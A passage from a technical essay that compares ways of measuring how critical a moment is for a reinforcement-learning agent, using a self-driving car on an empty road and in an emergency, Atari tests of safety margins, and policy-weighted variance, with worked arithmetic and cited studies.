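Uniform weighting makes the result depend on how the designer divides the controls. Suppose the car has four actions instead of ten: hold course, brake fully, turn hard left and turn hard right. On the same empty road, with the same walls and speed, both hard turns crash, so the mean action value is -50 and the variance is 2,500. In the emergency, only full braking avoids the lorry, so three of the four actions crash.

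| | Empty road, ten actions | Emergency, ten actions | Empty road, four actions | Emergency, four actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Variance | 900 | 900 | 2,500 | 1,875 |
| Best minus average | 10 | 90 | 50 | 75 |

With four actions, the variance ranks the empty road above the emergency. Best minus average still ranks the emergency higher, but the gap between the two states shrinks from 80 points to 25. A threshold of 40, which worked well with ten actions, would now mark both states as critical. Entropy on the empty road also falls, from 2.2 with nine safe actions to 0.7 with two, if the policy divides its probability equally among them.

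The range stays at 100 throughout because it depends only on the best and worst actions. Splitting "hold course" into fifty slightly different commands would not change it either. The drawback is that the range would also be 100 if only one action in a million hit the wall.

Dividing the controls more finely doesn't solve the problem. Huang and colleagues' 200 steering commands are evenly spaced, and Karino and colleagues' 1,000 random samples approximate an even spread over a continuous range. Both therefore weight a group of actions by how much of the control range it occupies, and the designer decides how that range maps onto the wheels.

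Suppose the command is a number between -1 and 1, and any steering angle above 19 degrees in either direction ends in the wall. If the angle is 38 degrees times the command, half of all commands crash and best minus average is 50. If the designer instead multiplies 38 degrees by the cube of the command, to allow finer control near the centre, the car can still reach the same steering angles, but only about 21% of commands crash. Best minus average falls to 21, and the variance falls from 2,500 to about 1,640.

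## How long a wrong action must last before the car crashes

Every score so far for the empty road is based on the assumption that turning hard for a tenth of a second puts the car into the wall. A real car takes longer to cross its lane, and the driver can steer back in that time.

### The last moment at which steering back still works

Suppose the side of the car is 1.5 m from the wall, and the hard turn accelerates it sideways at 4 m/s². After t seconds the car has moved 2t² metres toward the wall and has a sideways speed of 4t. To get rid of that speed, the driver steers the other way just as hard. This takes another t seconds, in which the car moves a further 2t² metres toward the wall. The whole excursion is 4t² metres, so the car just touches the wall when

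4t² = 1.5, or t = √(1.5 / 4) ≈ 0.61 s

An agent that decides ten times a second can therefore turn hard toward the wall for six steps in a row and still recover, with 6 cm to spare. After seven steps, it would need 1.96 m to recover, which is more than it has. If it never corrects, the car hits the wall after 0.87 s. For the last quarter of a second, it is in a dead end, where no action can prevent the crash.

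This calculation is rough. It assumes that the sideways acceleration starts and reverses instantly, whereas a real steering motor and real tyres take time to respond. If the car drifted for 0.2 s between the turn and the counter-turn, the limit would fall to 0.52 s, or five steps. The calculation also assumes a perfect correction and ignores both braking and the car's rotation, which swings a front corner toward the wall. The limit is √(d/a), where d is the distance to spare and a is the sideways acceleration, so a car with only half a metre to spare can recover from three wrong steps. With the original 1.5 m and an acceleration of 8 m/s², which is close to the maximum for ordinary tyres on a dry road, it can recover from four.

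At 25 m/s, a car with 3 m between its axles reaches a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² with its front wheels turned by only about 1.1 degrees, while Sisask and colleagues' cars can command 38 degrees. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) did a similar calculation in *Testing Between the Test Cases* for camera-based steering networks in a simulator. Their car drove at 8.9 m/s with 0.67 m between its side and the edge of the lane. A constant steering error of 0.84 degrees carries that car to the edge in 1.85 s, a duration they fitted to the laps on which cars began to leave the lane. By the same equation, the same error at 25 m/s would carry the car 5.2 m sideways in that time.

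Steering engineers already work with such limits. *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving* (Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues, 2020), written for the Japanese manufacturer JTEKT, considers a car whose automatic steering fails in a bend, so that the wheels straighten and the car runs on toward the edge of its lane. The car leaves the lane after 0.99 s in a bend of 380 m radius at 100 km/h, and after 0.74 s in a tighter bend of 88 m radius at 50 km/h. After the paper's allowance of 0.5 s for the car to settle once the steering works again, a backup system has 0.49 s to take over in the wide bend and 0.24 s in the tight one.

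Traffic engineers have names for the same quantity. In their review, Westhofen and colleagues define the time to manoeuvre as the latest moment at which a given manoeuvre, such as braking or steering, still avoids the collision. The time to react is the latest such moment over a set of manoeuvres. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) applies the idea to logged trips that end in a collision. An algorithm searches for the moment after which no evasive manoeuvre would have prevented the collision. Researchers can then check whether a safety metric gave its warning before that moment, and how long before.

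A human supervisor has very little time to intervene. Ghalan and colleagues use a reaction time to surprises of roughly 1.5 s, taken from studies of drivers. A supervisor who responded to the hard turn would still be reacting when the car hit the wall, so a useful warning has to come before the turn begins.

### What a single step can still change

If a competent driver takes over again after one step, all ten actions on the empty road return 0, so the range, the variance and best minus average are also 0. In the emergency, all three measures keep their earlier values, because braking one step late means travelling another 2.5 m at full speed, and the lorry is too close for the car to then stop in time. Even the range, which was 100 in both states before, now distinguishes the emergency from the empty road.

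However, this depends on how often the agent decides. If an agent decides only once a second, any hard turn it chooses lasts a full second, which is long enough to crash the car. For that agent, the range on the empty road is 100, even though the car and the walls are the same. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves more generally that as the time between decisions shrinks, the effect of any one action on the expected return shrinks in proportion. In the limit, the action values no longer show which action is best.

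The proof requires the system to behave smoothly, but a crash is an abrupt change. At the edge of a dead end, the return can drop from 0 to -100 in a single step, however short the step is. So as the step gets shorter, the score vanishes on an empty road but not in an emergency.

### Random slips and lasting faults

The exploring agent described earlier, which takes a random action one time in ten, picks the hard turn in 1% of its steps. If one step were enough to cause a crash, its chance of crashing within a minute, or 600 steps, would be

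1 - 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

Seven hard turns in a row have a probability of 0.01⁷, or one in 100 trillion, for any given starting step. At ten steps a second, that is about once in 320,000 years of continuous driving. Other sequences, such as five hard turns followed by three steps of drifting, would also end in the wall, but the total chance is still negligible. This kind of exploration therefore does not make the empty road critical, because the agent draws each random action independently and its policy steers the car back between them.

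Random exploration is more likely to cause a crash if the agent repeats its random actions. In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) regard the lack of persistence as the main limitation of ordinary random exploration, because the agent dithers and stays close to where it started. They therefore repeat each random action for a random length of time. If one repeated action in ten lasted seven steps or more, the agent would begin a fatal turn about once in 1,000 decisions, or every couple of minutes on the empty road.

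A brief fault is usually harmless, but it can cause a hazard if it occurs at the wrong moment. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, injected random, short-lived errors into driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu, and found no safety hazards in 5,000 experiments over several weeks. The software recalculated and smoothed its commands many times a second, so a wrong value rarely lasted long enough to matter, and many scenes left room for an error anyway. A targeted search then picked out 561 faults likely to be dangerous, of which 460 caused hazards, all in 68 of 7,200 scenes.

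Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that a momentary hardware error can leave a lasting change in a neural network's stored weights, and that this change affects one camera frame after another. In their simulations of a commercial driver-assistance system, the worst of these errors led to accidents within seconds.

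Ghalan and colleagues had to distinguish brief errors from lasting ones when they chose a safety test for how much fog, darkness or low sun could alter a network's steering. They first judged each network by its largest deviation on any single frame, but this rejected networks that drove cleanly and ranked two of the test cases in the wrong order. They switched to the average deviation along the road, in which spikes to the left and right cancel but a small bias in one direction remains.

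### True criticality: replacing n actions with random ones

The measures in the previous section all change one action. Grushin and colleagues change several in a row, and define true criticality as

c(t, n; π) = E[R | π] - E[R | π′(t, n)]

R is the discounted return from time t onward, and π is the agent's policy. The perturbed policy π′(t, n) is the same as π except during the n steps starting at t, when it chooses uniformly at random among all actions, including the one π would have taken. After those steps, π controls the car again, so the return also reflects how well the agent recovers.

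When n = 1 and the policy always picks the best action, the first term is max Q(s, a) and the second is the unweighted average of the action values. The difference between them was 10 on the empty road and 90 in the emergency when one step was enough to crash.

For larger n, the action values of the current state no longer suffice, since each random action leads to a new state in which the next one takes effect. With ten actions and seven steps there are ten million possible sequences. Grushin and colleagues therefore estimate the average by simulation:

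1. Run the agent up to time t and save the state of the simulator.
2. Let the policy continue, and add up the discounted rewards.
3. Go back to the saved state, take n random actions, let the policy continue, and add up the rewards again.
4. Repeat step 3 until the average is precise enough, then subtract it from the total in step 2.

They made at least ten runs in step 3 and stopped when they had 95% confidence that the average was within 0.2 of the true value. Each run covered 459 steps, because with a discount factor of 0.99 anything later makes up about 1% of the total. For a car that decides ten times a second, this is 46 seconds of driving. Ten runs for each of the six values of n in their experiments would take 46 minutes of simulated driving to judge one moment.

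The method also needs a way to return to the same moment, either by restoring a saved simulator state or by replaying the episode from the start, which requires a fully predictable simulator. Neither is possible on a real street.

While the agent is running, a quick estimate has to stand in for true criticality. Grushin and colleagues call it a proxy, and theirs are the range and the log-probability gap from the previous section. Neither figure means much to a supervisor, so they converted both into safety margins. The safety margin at time t, for a tolerated loss ζ, is the largest n for which

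c(t, n′; π) ≤ ζ for every n′ from 0 to n

To estimate the margin from the proxy, they collected pairs of proxy and true values from many episodes. For each proxy value and each number of random steps, n, they found the loss that 95% of cases stay below. The estimated margin is the largest n for which this loss remains within the tolerance. A lookup table gives this margin for the current proxy value and the chosen tolerance.

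An earlier two-page paper, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023), illustrates the idea with the table-tennis game Pong. An agent that keeps the ball centred on its paddle can make a few mistakes and still return the ball, but one that plays the ball near the paddle's edge may lose the point with its next wrong move. Similarly, a car half a metre from the wall can crash after fewer wrong actions than a car in the middle of its lane.

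### Random turns partly cancel

Random steering approximates a sustained turn poorly. For example, a car might have only two commands, hard left and hard right, each of which accelerates it sideways at 4 m/s². It can drive almost straight by switching between them. The car is in the middle of the road, with a wall 1.5 m away on each side, and the penalty for a crash is 100 points, as before.

If the car holds one command for seven steps, it always crashes. With seven random commands, it crashes only if all seven are the same, which happens in 2 of the 128 possible sequences. The true criticality for n = 7 is therefore 1.6. For n = 8, 14 of the 256 possible sequences cause a crash, so the true criticality is 5.5.

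| Number of steps | Loss if the car holds one command | True criticality (random commands) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 100 | 5.5 |

A supervisor who tolerates an expected loss of 5 points would get a safety margin of seven steps, but seven steps in the same direction would kill everyone on board. A supervisor could easily misread the margin as the number of wrong actions the car can survive, though it is correct by Grushin and colleagues' definition.

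Random commands don't cancel out for ever. When they happen to favour one side, the car gains sideways speed and keeps it until later commands remove it. After 32 random steps, the car would typically be displaced by about 4 m if nothing were in the way, so most of these sequences end in the wall. True criticality eventually reflects the danger on the empty road, but it is far too low at seven or eight steps, when a sustained turn first causes a crash.

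More frequent decisions make the problem worse. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) gives the example of a point that moves left or right at one unit per second for two seconds, choosing its direction at random at each step. It earns a reward only if it ends at least one unit from where it started. It succeeds half the time with two decisions, 4% of the time with twenty, and about one time in a trillion with 200. Likewise, a car that decided a hundred times a second would look safer when given random actions for the same length of time, but a jammed steering motor would still carry it into the wall just as quickly.

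One could change the measure to draw a single random action and hold it for all n steps. With seven steps, the two-command car would then score 100, and the original empty-road state, where one of the ten actions is a hard turn, would score 10. Best minus average also gives 10 if we assume one step is enough to cause a crash, but the changed measure makes the number of steps explicit. It would still give the hard turn the same weight as holding course.

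### Tests in Pong and Beamrider

Grushin and colleagues tested their method on two Atari games, Pong and Beamrider. In Beamrider, the player pilots a ship and shoots at enemy ships. For each game they trained one agent with APE-X, an algorithm that learns action values, and another with A3C, which learns action probabilities. The Pong agents were close to perfect, with average scores between 20 and 21 out of 21. The Beamrider agents played at an intermediate level.

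They ran 1,000 episodes for each pair of game and agent. In each episode, they picked one moment and replaced 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 actions starting there. They picked the moment at random in half the episodes. In the rest, they picked moments that covered the whole range of proxy values, because high values are rare. Collecting the data took about a week on a single desktop machine.

Duration also mattered in the games. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, one random action did little harm unless the proxy was above 5, but sixteen random actions usually caused some loss even when the proxy was as low as 1. The 95% limits were reasonably accurate when tested on 200 moments not used to calculate them. The loss stayed within the limit in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the game, the agent and n.

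In Pong, the APE-X agent often lost less after 32 random actions than after 16. Grushin and colleagues investigated and found that the agent could remain "confused" after the random actions ended and lose a second point while its own policy was back in control. This matters for the car because the 0.61 s limit assumes a driver who corrects the turn perfectly. An agent that has rarely been sideways near a wall may correct it badly, so its limit could be well under six steps.

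The test most relevant to a supervisor covered the last steps before the agent's ship was destroyed in 100 episodes of Beamrider. The table gives the average safety margin, in steps, for a tolerated loss of 1.

| Agent | All moments | Four steps before destruction | Two steps before | One step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 4.7 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| A3C | 9.2 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

Just before destruction, the proxy was in the top 5% of its values in 47% of cases for the A3C agent and 22% for the APE-X agent. A proxy unrelated to danger would be that high in about 5% of cases, so the proxy is informative for both agents. Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the A3C agent's losses.

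This seems optimistic. At that threshold a supervisor would miss 53% of the losses for one agent and 78% for the other. The figures are also for the moment just before the ship is destroyed, which may be too late to save it. Four steps earlier, the APE-X agent's margin was barely below its average. In a car that decides ten times a second, four steps are 0.4 s, far less than a person needs to react. The A3C agent's margin had already fallen a long way four steps before the loss, so earlier warnings may be possible with some agents.

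These test environments are games rather than driving tasks. Grushin and colleagues suggest freight transport and drones as applications, but they leave for later work the questions of whether margins measured in a simulator hold in the real world and whether those margins help human supervisors.

### When the policy itself is about to make the mistake

True criticality compares random actions with what the agent was going to do, so it goes wrong when the agent was going to do something terrible. Assume once more that one step of hard turning is fatal. On the empty road, a policy picks the hard turn now and would drive well afterwards. Its expected return is -100, while a random action gives -10, so

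c = -100 - (-10) = -90

The negative value means that the agent would do better to act at random. However many random actions the agent takes, c never rises above 0, because no sequence can be worse than a certain crash. The safety margin, as formally defined, is therefore unlimited just before the car hits the wall.

If the policy keeps turning until impact, a single random action only delays the crash, so the true criticality is about 0, like the score of the swerving policy discussed earlier.

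Grushin and colleagues admit this weakness. They considered comparing random actions with the best possible policy instead, which would give 10 on the empty road whatever the agent intended. They rejected the idea because finding a near-perfect policy may be harder than the original problem, but they list a better definition among their aims for future work.

Their main reply is that the proxy usually stays high even when the agent makes a mistake. An agent learns its action values and probabilities from many similar situations, and in most of them its policy is right and the choice matters. Those estimates therefore still indicate that the choice is important when the agent gets it wrong. The Beamrider results partly support this, since the agents' own actions led to the destruction of the ship and the proxy was often high just beforehand.

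On the empty road, whether the proxy warns a supervisor about a hard turn depends on why the agent turns. If the agent mistakes a shadow for a barrier, it expects to crash if it holds course and to be safe if it turns hard. Its action values are far apart, so the proxy is high and the supervisor gets a warning, though perhaps not in time. If the agent has never learned that hard turns are dangerous, it rates all ten actions about equally and may choose the turn for a trivial advantage. The proxy is then as low as on any other stretch of open road.

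## Weighting each action by the agent's own policy

Most of the measures so far, including the true criticality of Grushin and colleagues, treat all actions as equally likely. When Spielberg and Azaria introduced the empty-road example, they suggested giving "a higher weight to more plausible actions", perhaps based on how the agent currently behaves, but they did not say how to calculate the weights.

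Their 2022 paper on varying step numbers does. Spielberg and Azaria propose multiplying each expected return by the probability that the agent takes that action, and then computing the weighted variance:

weighted variance(s) = Σ π(a|s) [Q(s, a) - V(s)]²

Here V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) is the policy's average return from state s. This is Karino and colleagues' general formula with the agent's action probabilities in place of uniform ones.

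Read literally, the instruction to multiply each return by its action's probability before taking the variance would give a much worse measure. Suppose a policy brakes fully 99% of the time in the emergency and divides the remaining 1% equally among the nine crashing actions. The ordinary variance of the ten products is about 0.001. If we add 100 to every return, so that safety counts as 100 and a crash as 0, that variance rises to 882, although the differences between the returns are the same. The weighted variance is 99 in both cases, so it is presumably what Spielberg and Azaria meant.

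In the worked examples, the weighted variance depends only on p, the total probability that the policy gives to crashing actions:

weighted variance = 100² × p(1 - p)

Dividing the controls differently no longer changes the score, as long as the car drives the same way.

### Should the score go up or down?

It is unclear what Spielberg and Azaria wanted the new formula to do on the empty road. The 2022 paper says that the plain variance might be low there, and that the definition may need refining to "capture these scenarios". This seems to mean that the road is critical and that a better formula should score it higher than the plain variance does.

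Their first paper, which does not mention a low variance, suggests the opposite. Giving plausible actions more weight would reduce the influence of the sudden turn, so on this reading the empty road should get a lower score.

The formula lowers the score for a careful driver. If the policy makes the hard turn once in a thousand decisions, the weighted variance is 10, compared with a plain variance of 900. The weighted variance exceeds 900 only if the policy makes the turn with a probability between 10% and 90%. The two readings might be compatible if "these scenarios" means drivers who are likely to swerve. But if a single turn is fatal, an agent that swerves that often would probably hit the wall within a second, so a warning about the empty road would come very late.

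Spielberg and Azaria also think the weighted version may be closer to what people regard as critical, though they did not ask anyone. A driving teacher would probably agree with the low score for a careful driver on the empty road, but disagree with the score for the emergency.

### The same score for a good driver and a terrible one

If a competent policy has a 1% chance of choosing a crashing action in the emergency, the weighted variance is 99, about ten times the figure for the careful driver on the empty road. Plain variance is 900 in both states, so weighting looks like an improvement.

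However, the improvement comes entirely from the assumption that the policy is ten times more likely to crash in the emergency. If its crash probability were 0.1% in both states, both would score 10. Nine of the ten actions in the emergency are fatal, but they affect the score only to the extent that the policy chooses them.

A policy with a 99% chance of crashing also scores 99, because p(1 - p) is the same for 1% and 99%. A deterministic policy scores 0 everywhere, so it scores 0 in the emergency whether it brakes or drives into the lorry.

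The symmetry makes more sense if we think of the weighted variance as a measure of how much an agent can learn from its own attempts. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves a related result for language models. The expected gradient, or the average signal for updating the model's parameters, is close to zero when the reward has a small standard deviation under the model's own policy. The result also covers proximal policy optimization, the algorithm used to train several of the self-play driving agents described earlier.

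The emergency shows why. Suppose a single adjustable number θ sets the probability of crashing through the usual logistic curve, p = 1 / (1 + e^-θ). The expected return is -100p, and its slope with respect to θ has a magnitude of

100 × p(1 - p)

This is exactly one hundredth of the weighted variance. It is 25 for an undecided policy with p = 0.5, but only 0.99 for a policy that nearly always brakes or nearly always crashes. The policy that nearly always brakes has little left to learn, while the one that nearly always crashes still has to learn to brake but rarely tries it, and so rarely gets evidence that braking works.

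Developers of driving models have run into this problem. In *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model that writes out its reasoning about a camera image before planning a trajectory. In difficult scenes, such as emergency evasions and unprotected left turns, every trajectory the model tried could receive a driving score of zero. The team calls these situations critical, but their policy-weighted variance is also zero.

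Luo and colleagues therefore chose training scenes by sampling several trajectories per scene from the model and calculating the mean and variance of the reward. They discarded scenes with a high mean and low variance, which the model had mastered. They kept scenes with high variance, where the model was uncertain, and scenes with a low mean and low variance, where it consistently failed. They needed the mean because variance was low both in the scenes the model had mastered and in those where it consistently failed. This selection cut the training set from 85,000 scenes to 24,000.

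The model learns nothing just from keeping scenes where all its attempts fail, because its training method, like that of *FocusDrive*, gets no learning signal from a group of trajectories with equal scores. The team added a larger teacher model, which receives the failed plan and the recorded human trajectory and writes a diagnosis. The driving model then uses the diagnosis to try again, and any better attempt joins the group.

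Small samples also make this harder. During training, the team drew eight trajectories per scene. If a policy succeeds 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of cases, and the measured variance is 0 instead of 99. A policy that fails 1% of the time succeeds in all eight attempts just as often.

### Measuring the loss from the best action

To tell the good policy from the bad one, we can compare the policy's average return with the best available return:

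weighted shortfall(s) = max Q(s, a) - Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a)

This is best minus average with the agent's own probabilities as weights. In the worked examples it equals 100p.

| State and policy | Chance of a crashing action | Weighted variance | Weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road, careful policy | 0.1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| Emergency, competent policy | 1% | 99 | 1 |
| Emergency, mistaken policy | 99% | 99 | 99 |
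| Emergency, always brakes | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Emergency, never brakes | 100% | 0 | 100 |

The shortfall is 1 for the competent policy and 99 for the mistaken one, so a supervisor would know which car to watch. True criticality can't be used this way because it falls to zero or below when the policy itself is about to crash.

But the shortfall measures only the risk that a better choice could remove. In a dead end it is 0, because even the best action leads to the crash. In the emergency it is 0 for a policy that always brakes, even though nine of the ten actions would kill the passengers. That may be acceptable to a supervisor, who has no reason to take over from a car that is certain to brake. But it is no use to a safety assessor who wants to see how the car handles difficult moments, because the list would omit every moment the car handles perfectly.

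For small p, the weighted variance has the same limitation, because it is almost exactly 100 times the shortfall, as the first two rows of the table show. So for a good driver, Spielberg and Azaria's formula is close to a measure of risk multiplied by the severity of the crash.

Calculating the shortfall also requires correct action values, which an agent with a mistaken policy probably doesn't have. Suppose the agent mistakes the lorry for a bridge over the road and expects full braking to cause a collision from behind. It rates braking at -100 and the other nine actions at 0, and it gives those nine a combined probability of 99%. These estimates give a shortfall of 1, the same as for the competent policy. The true shortfall is 99, but calculating it requires better action values than the agent's.

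### Adding some random actions

A deterministic policy scores 0 because the actions it never takes have no weight. One possible repair is to give every action a small minimum weight. The following version is an illustration, not a published measure. It takes 95% of each weight from the policy and 5% from a uniform distribution over the |A| available actions:

w(a|s) = 0.95 π(a|s) + 0.05 / |A|

On the empty road, the careful policy's crash probability of 0.001 becomes a weight of 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00595, and the variance is about 59. In the emergency, the competent policy's crash probability of 0.01 becomes a weight of 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0545, and the variance is about 515.

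| State and policy | Variance, policy weights | Variance, mixed weights | Shortfall, mixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road, careful policy | 10 | 59 | 0.6 |
| Empty road, never turns hard | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Emergency, competent policy | 99 | 515 | 5.5 |
| Emergency, always brakes | 0 | 430 | 4.5 |
| Emergency, mistaken policy | 99 | 143 | 98.6 |
| Emergency, never brakes | 0 | 50 | 99.5 |

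The mixture works for good drivers because it scores the emergency far higher than the empty road, even if the policy is deterministic. It still fails for bad drivers. A threshold of 200 would flag the car that always brakes but miss the one that never brakes, which gets the same score as a perfect driver on an empty road.

The mixed shortfall puts all six cases in a sensible order. It is 95% of the policy-weighted shortfall plus 5% of best minus average, so it adds a measure of risk to a measure of how much the choice matters. The sum can hide which of the two is high. A policy that always brakes in the emergency scores 4.5, the same as one that turns into the wall in about 4% of its decisions on an empty road, even though a supervisor could ignore the first car and should stop the second immediately. Reporting the two figures separately would be clearer.

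Mixing also makes the score depend again on how the designer divides the controls into actions. With the four commands used earlier, the mixed variance is 253 on the empty road and 448 in the emergency, so most of the difference between the two states is gone. The 5% share is also arbitrary. With ten actions, a 50% share gives scores of about 480 and 2,480, and a 100% share makes both scores 900 again.

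### The novice and the professional

Spielberg and Azaria use an example from basketball to defend making criticality depend on the agent's policy. A position that offers a three-point shot seems less critical to a novice, who will probably miss, than to a professional, who is more likely to score. They argue that different states may therefore seem critical as an agent improves.

A policy can affect the weighted variance through the weights, which describe what the agent is likely to do now, and through the action values, which depend on how well it acts afterwards. Karino and colleagues separate these effects in their derivation, so an agent's later skill can affect their measure even though they weight all current actions equally.

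The basketball example concerns the action values, because the novice's problem is that the ball misses the basket after they decide to shoot. If novices make 10% of their three-point shots and professionals 40%, and not shooting is worth 0 points to both, then shooting is worth 0.3 points to the novice and 1.2 to the professional. With equal weights on shooting and not shooting, the variance is 0.0225 for the novice and 0.36 for the professional, so plain variance already gives the result that Spielberg and Azaria want.

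Weighting each action by the player's own policy can reverse which player the position is more critical for. If the novice shoots half the time, the novice's variance stays at 0.0225, the same as without weights. If the professional shoots 99% of the time, the professional's variance falls from 0.36 to about 0.014, so the position counts as more critical for the novice.

In driving, greater skill often makes a state less critical, because a good driver can recover from a bad action. Skill then raises the value of the worst action, rather than the best as in the basketball example. If one step of hard turning is not fatal in itself, the plain variance on the empty road is 0 for a competent driver, as before. For a driver who overcorrects and crashes in half of such recoveries, the hard turn has a value of -50 and the plain variance is 225.

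The example also differs from the first paper, in which Spielberg and Azaria based criticality on the best possible policy. They left that policy out of the definition in their 2022 paper because a person who judges criticality often doesn't know what the best policy is.

Spielberg and Azaria (2022) bring the policy back indirectly in another paper from the same year, *Criticality-Based Advice in Reinforcement Learning*. They suggest asking the person to imagine a near-optimal policy. They also expect a policy-dependent criticality to decrease as the agent becomes more confident, so that a teacher can stop giving advice the agent no longer needs. In the basketball example, by contrast, criticality increases with skill. The two statements are compatible only because confidence changes the weights and skill changes the action values.

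Weighted variance can rise before it falls as the agent grows more confident. An untrained agent that picks among the ten actions at random in the emergency has a weighted variance of 900. As it learns to brake, the variance rises to 2,500 when it brakes half the time, then falls to 99 when it brakes 99% of the time and to 1 at 99.99%. An agent that grows confident in the wrong action would also stop receiving advice.

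### Tests of policy weighting

Spielberg and Azaria tested the plain variance in Pong, but not the weighted variance, which they proposed in the same paper. An agent with a hand-written criticality function, which increased as the ball came closer, matched the computer opponent after about 3,500 games, roughly twice as fast as the standard one-step method. An agent that calculated criticality from the plain variance did worse, and only slightly better than a method that always uses the full return. Its criticality scores were correctly lower when the ball was moving away, but the difference was smaller than in the hand-written function. Spielberg and Azaria speculated that the weighted variance might do better and left the test for future work.

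The weighting might not have made much difference in that experiment. The agent acted entirely at random for the first 2,000 games, so the weighted and plain variances were identical during that time. The share of random moves then fell steadily to 10% by game 5,000, so it was still 55% at game 3,500. With three possible moves, the agent's preferred move would then have had a weight of 63% and the others 18% each.

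The paper on advice also used criticality functions written in advance by people. In a small grid world, the function marked radioactive cells and their neighbours as critical. Across 100 runs per method, an agent that received advice in those cells learned faster than one that received it in states where its own action values had a wide range.

The second experiment, also in Pong, comes a little closer to testing this weighting. Spielberg and Azaria multiplied a hand-written function by the agent's uncertainty, measured by how much several estimates of the same action values disagreed. They regard this uncertainty as a form of policy-dependent criticality. An agent that asked for advice when the product was high drew level with its opponent after about 450 games, compared with 700 for uncertainty alone. Asking only when both values were high took about 600 games. *Criticality-Based Advice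 in Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2022), a two-page summary of the work, reports that this stricter rule did slightly worse than uncertainty alone later in training. Spielberg and Azaria ran each method only five times. The results suggest that human judgement and the agent's own state of learning work well together, but disagreement between estimates is not the same as action probabilities.

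*CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures policy-weighted spread directly, though in language-model agents that search the web to answer questions, not in driving agents. It defines a state's criticality as the standard deviation of the final reward when the agent samples its next action from its own policy and then always takes its most likely action. This is the square root of a policy-weighted variance, where the weights come from the sampled policy and the later actions come from the greedy one.

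The measurements covered 294 states from 70 tasks. In more than half of the states, choosing the action again had almost no effect on the outcome. About 10% had a standard deviation above 0.4. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a state can exceed 0.4 only if between 20% and 80% of the sampled actions lead to a correct answer. On the same scale, the emergency with the competent driver scores 0.1. A cut-off at 0.4 would therefore find states where the agent could easily choose either a good or a bad action, but would miss an emergency that it nearly always handles well.

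Shen and colleagues found that critical states had higher entropy, and they used entropy to choose where to train because it takes less computation to estimate. Huang and colleagues look for low entropy instead. Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. A policy that puts all its probability on one action has an entropy of 0 and a policy-weighted spread of 0, however dangerous the alternatives. Shen and colleagues' training method gave more accurate answers than the standard method while updating on 72% fewer actions. This supports using policy weighting to find where an agent can still learn, although the training itself relied on entropy.

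None of these experiments applied the weighted variance to individual steering decisions. Sampling would be a problem there because the actions that matter are so rare. If a careful policy makes the hard turn once in a thousand decisions, a sample of 1,000 actions has a 37% chance of containing no hard turn. The estimated criticality of the empty road would then be 0.

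## Taking plausibility from driving data, normal behaviour or a worst case

A policy's own probabilities give almost no weight to mistakes that the agent rarely makes. Plausibility can also come from recordings of real traffic, a description of normal driving, the assumptions in a standard, or an opponent that searches for the most damaging mistake. Researchers developed most of these methods to test automated cars, so they usually weight the actions of other road users. Each method needs some adapting before it applies to a car that turns into a wall on an empty road.

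### How often other drivers do something dangerous

Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, wanted to estimate a car's crash rate without driving hundreds of millions of miles. In one of their examples, another vehicle changes lane directly in front of the car. Two numbers describe the scenario: the gap at that moment and the difference in speed. Its criticality combines two probabilities:

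- The exposure frequency is how often the scenario occurs in recorded human driving.
- The manoeuvre challenge is how likely a stand-in model of the car is to crash in it.

Multiplying the probability of a scenario by the probability of a crash once it occurs gives the probability that the scenario occurs and ends in a crash. A lane change that leaves a gap of 1 m may make a crash almost unavoidable, but hardly anyone makes one. A gap of 60 m is common and harmless. The scenarios that matter most lie between these extremes, and the team criticises most earlier methods for overvaluing the worst cases.

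The tester then runs critical scenarios more often than they occur on the road and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose one lane change in 10,000 leaves a dangerously small gap, and the car crashes in 10% of these and in no others. Its crash rate is then one in 100,000. If the tester uses such a gap in half the tests, the car crashes in 5% of all tests. The tester then weights each crash by the gap's frequency on the road divided by its frequency in the tests, which is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. This gives the true rate, 0.05 × 0.0002 = 0.00001, from far fewer tests.

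*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (2019) found in three case studies that this made evaluation several orders of magnitude faster than road tests, with the same accuracy. One weakness is the stand-in model, which may crash in different scenarios from the real car. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) therefore used a version that adapts the set of scenarios to the car under test.

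The same arithmetic could cover the car's own actions, with the hard turn in place of the other vehicle's lane change, but exposure would then include how often the state itself occurs. Suppose half of all decisions take place on an empty road, and the car makes a fatal turn in one out of every billion of those. Suppose also that the emergency occurs once in ten million decisions, and the car fails to brake in 10% of emergencies. A billion decisions would then include, on average, 0.5 crashes on empty roads and 10 in emergencies. If the car instead made the fatal turn once in every ten million empty-road decisions, there would be 50 crashes on empty roads, and a tester should spend more time there than on the emergency.

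A supervisor should not use this ranking, because once a lorry has stopped in front of the car, how rarely lorries do so makes no difference. The supervisor needs to compare a 10% chance of a crash with a one-in-ten-million chance.

### Discarding moments when other vehicles can't cause a crash

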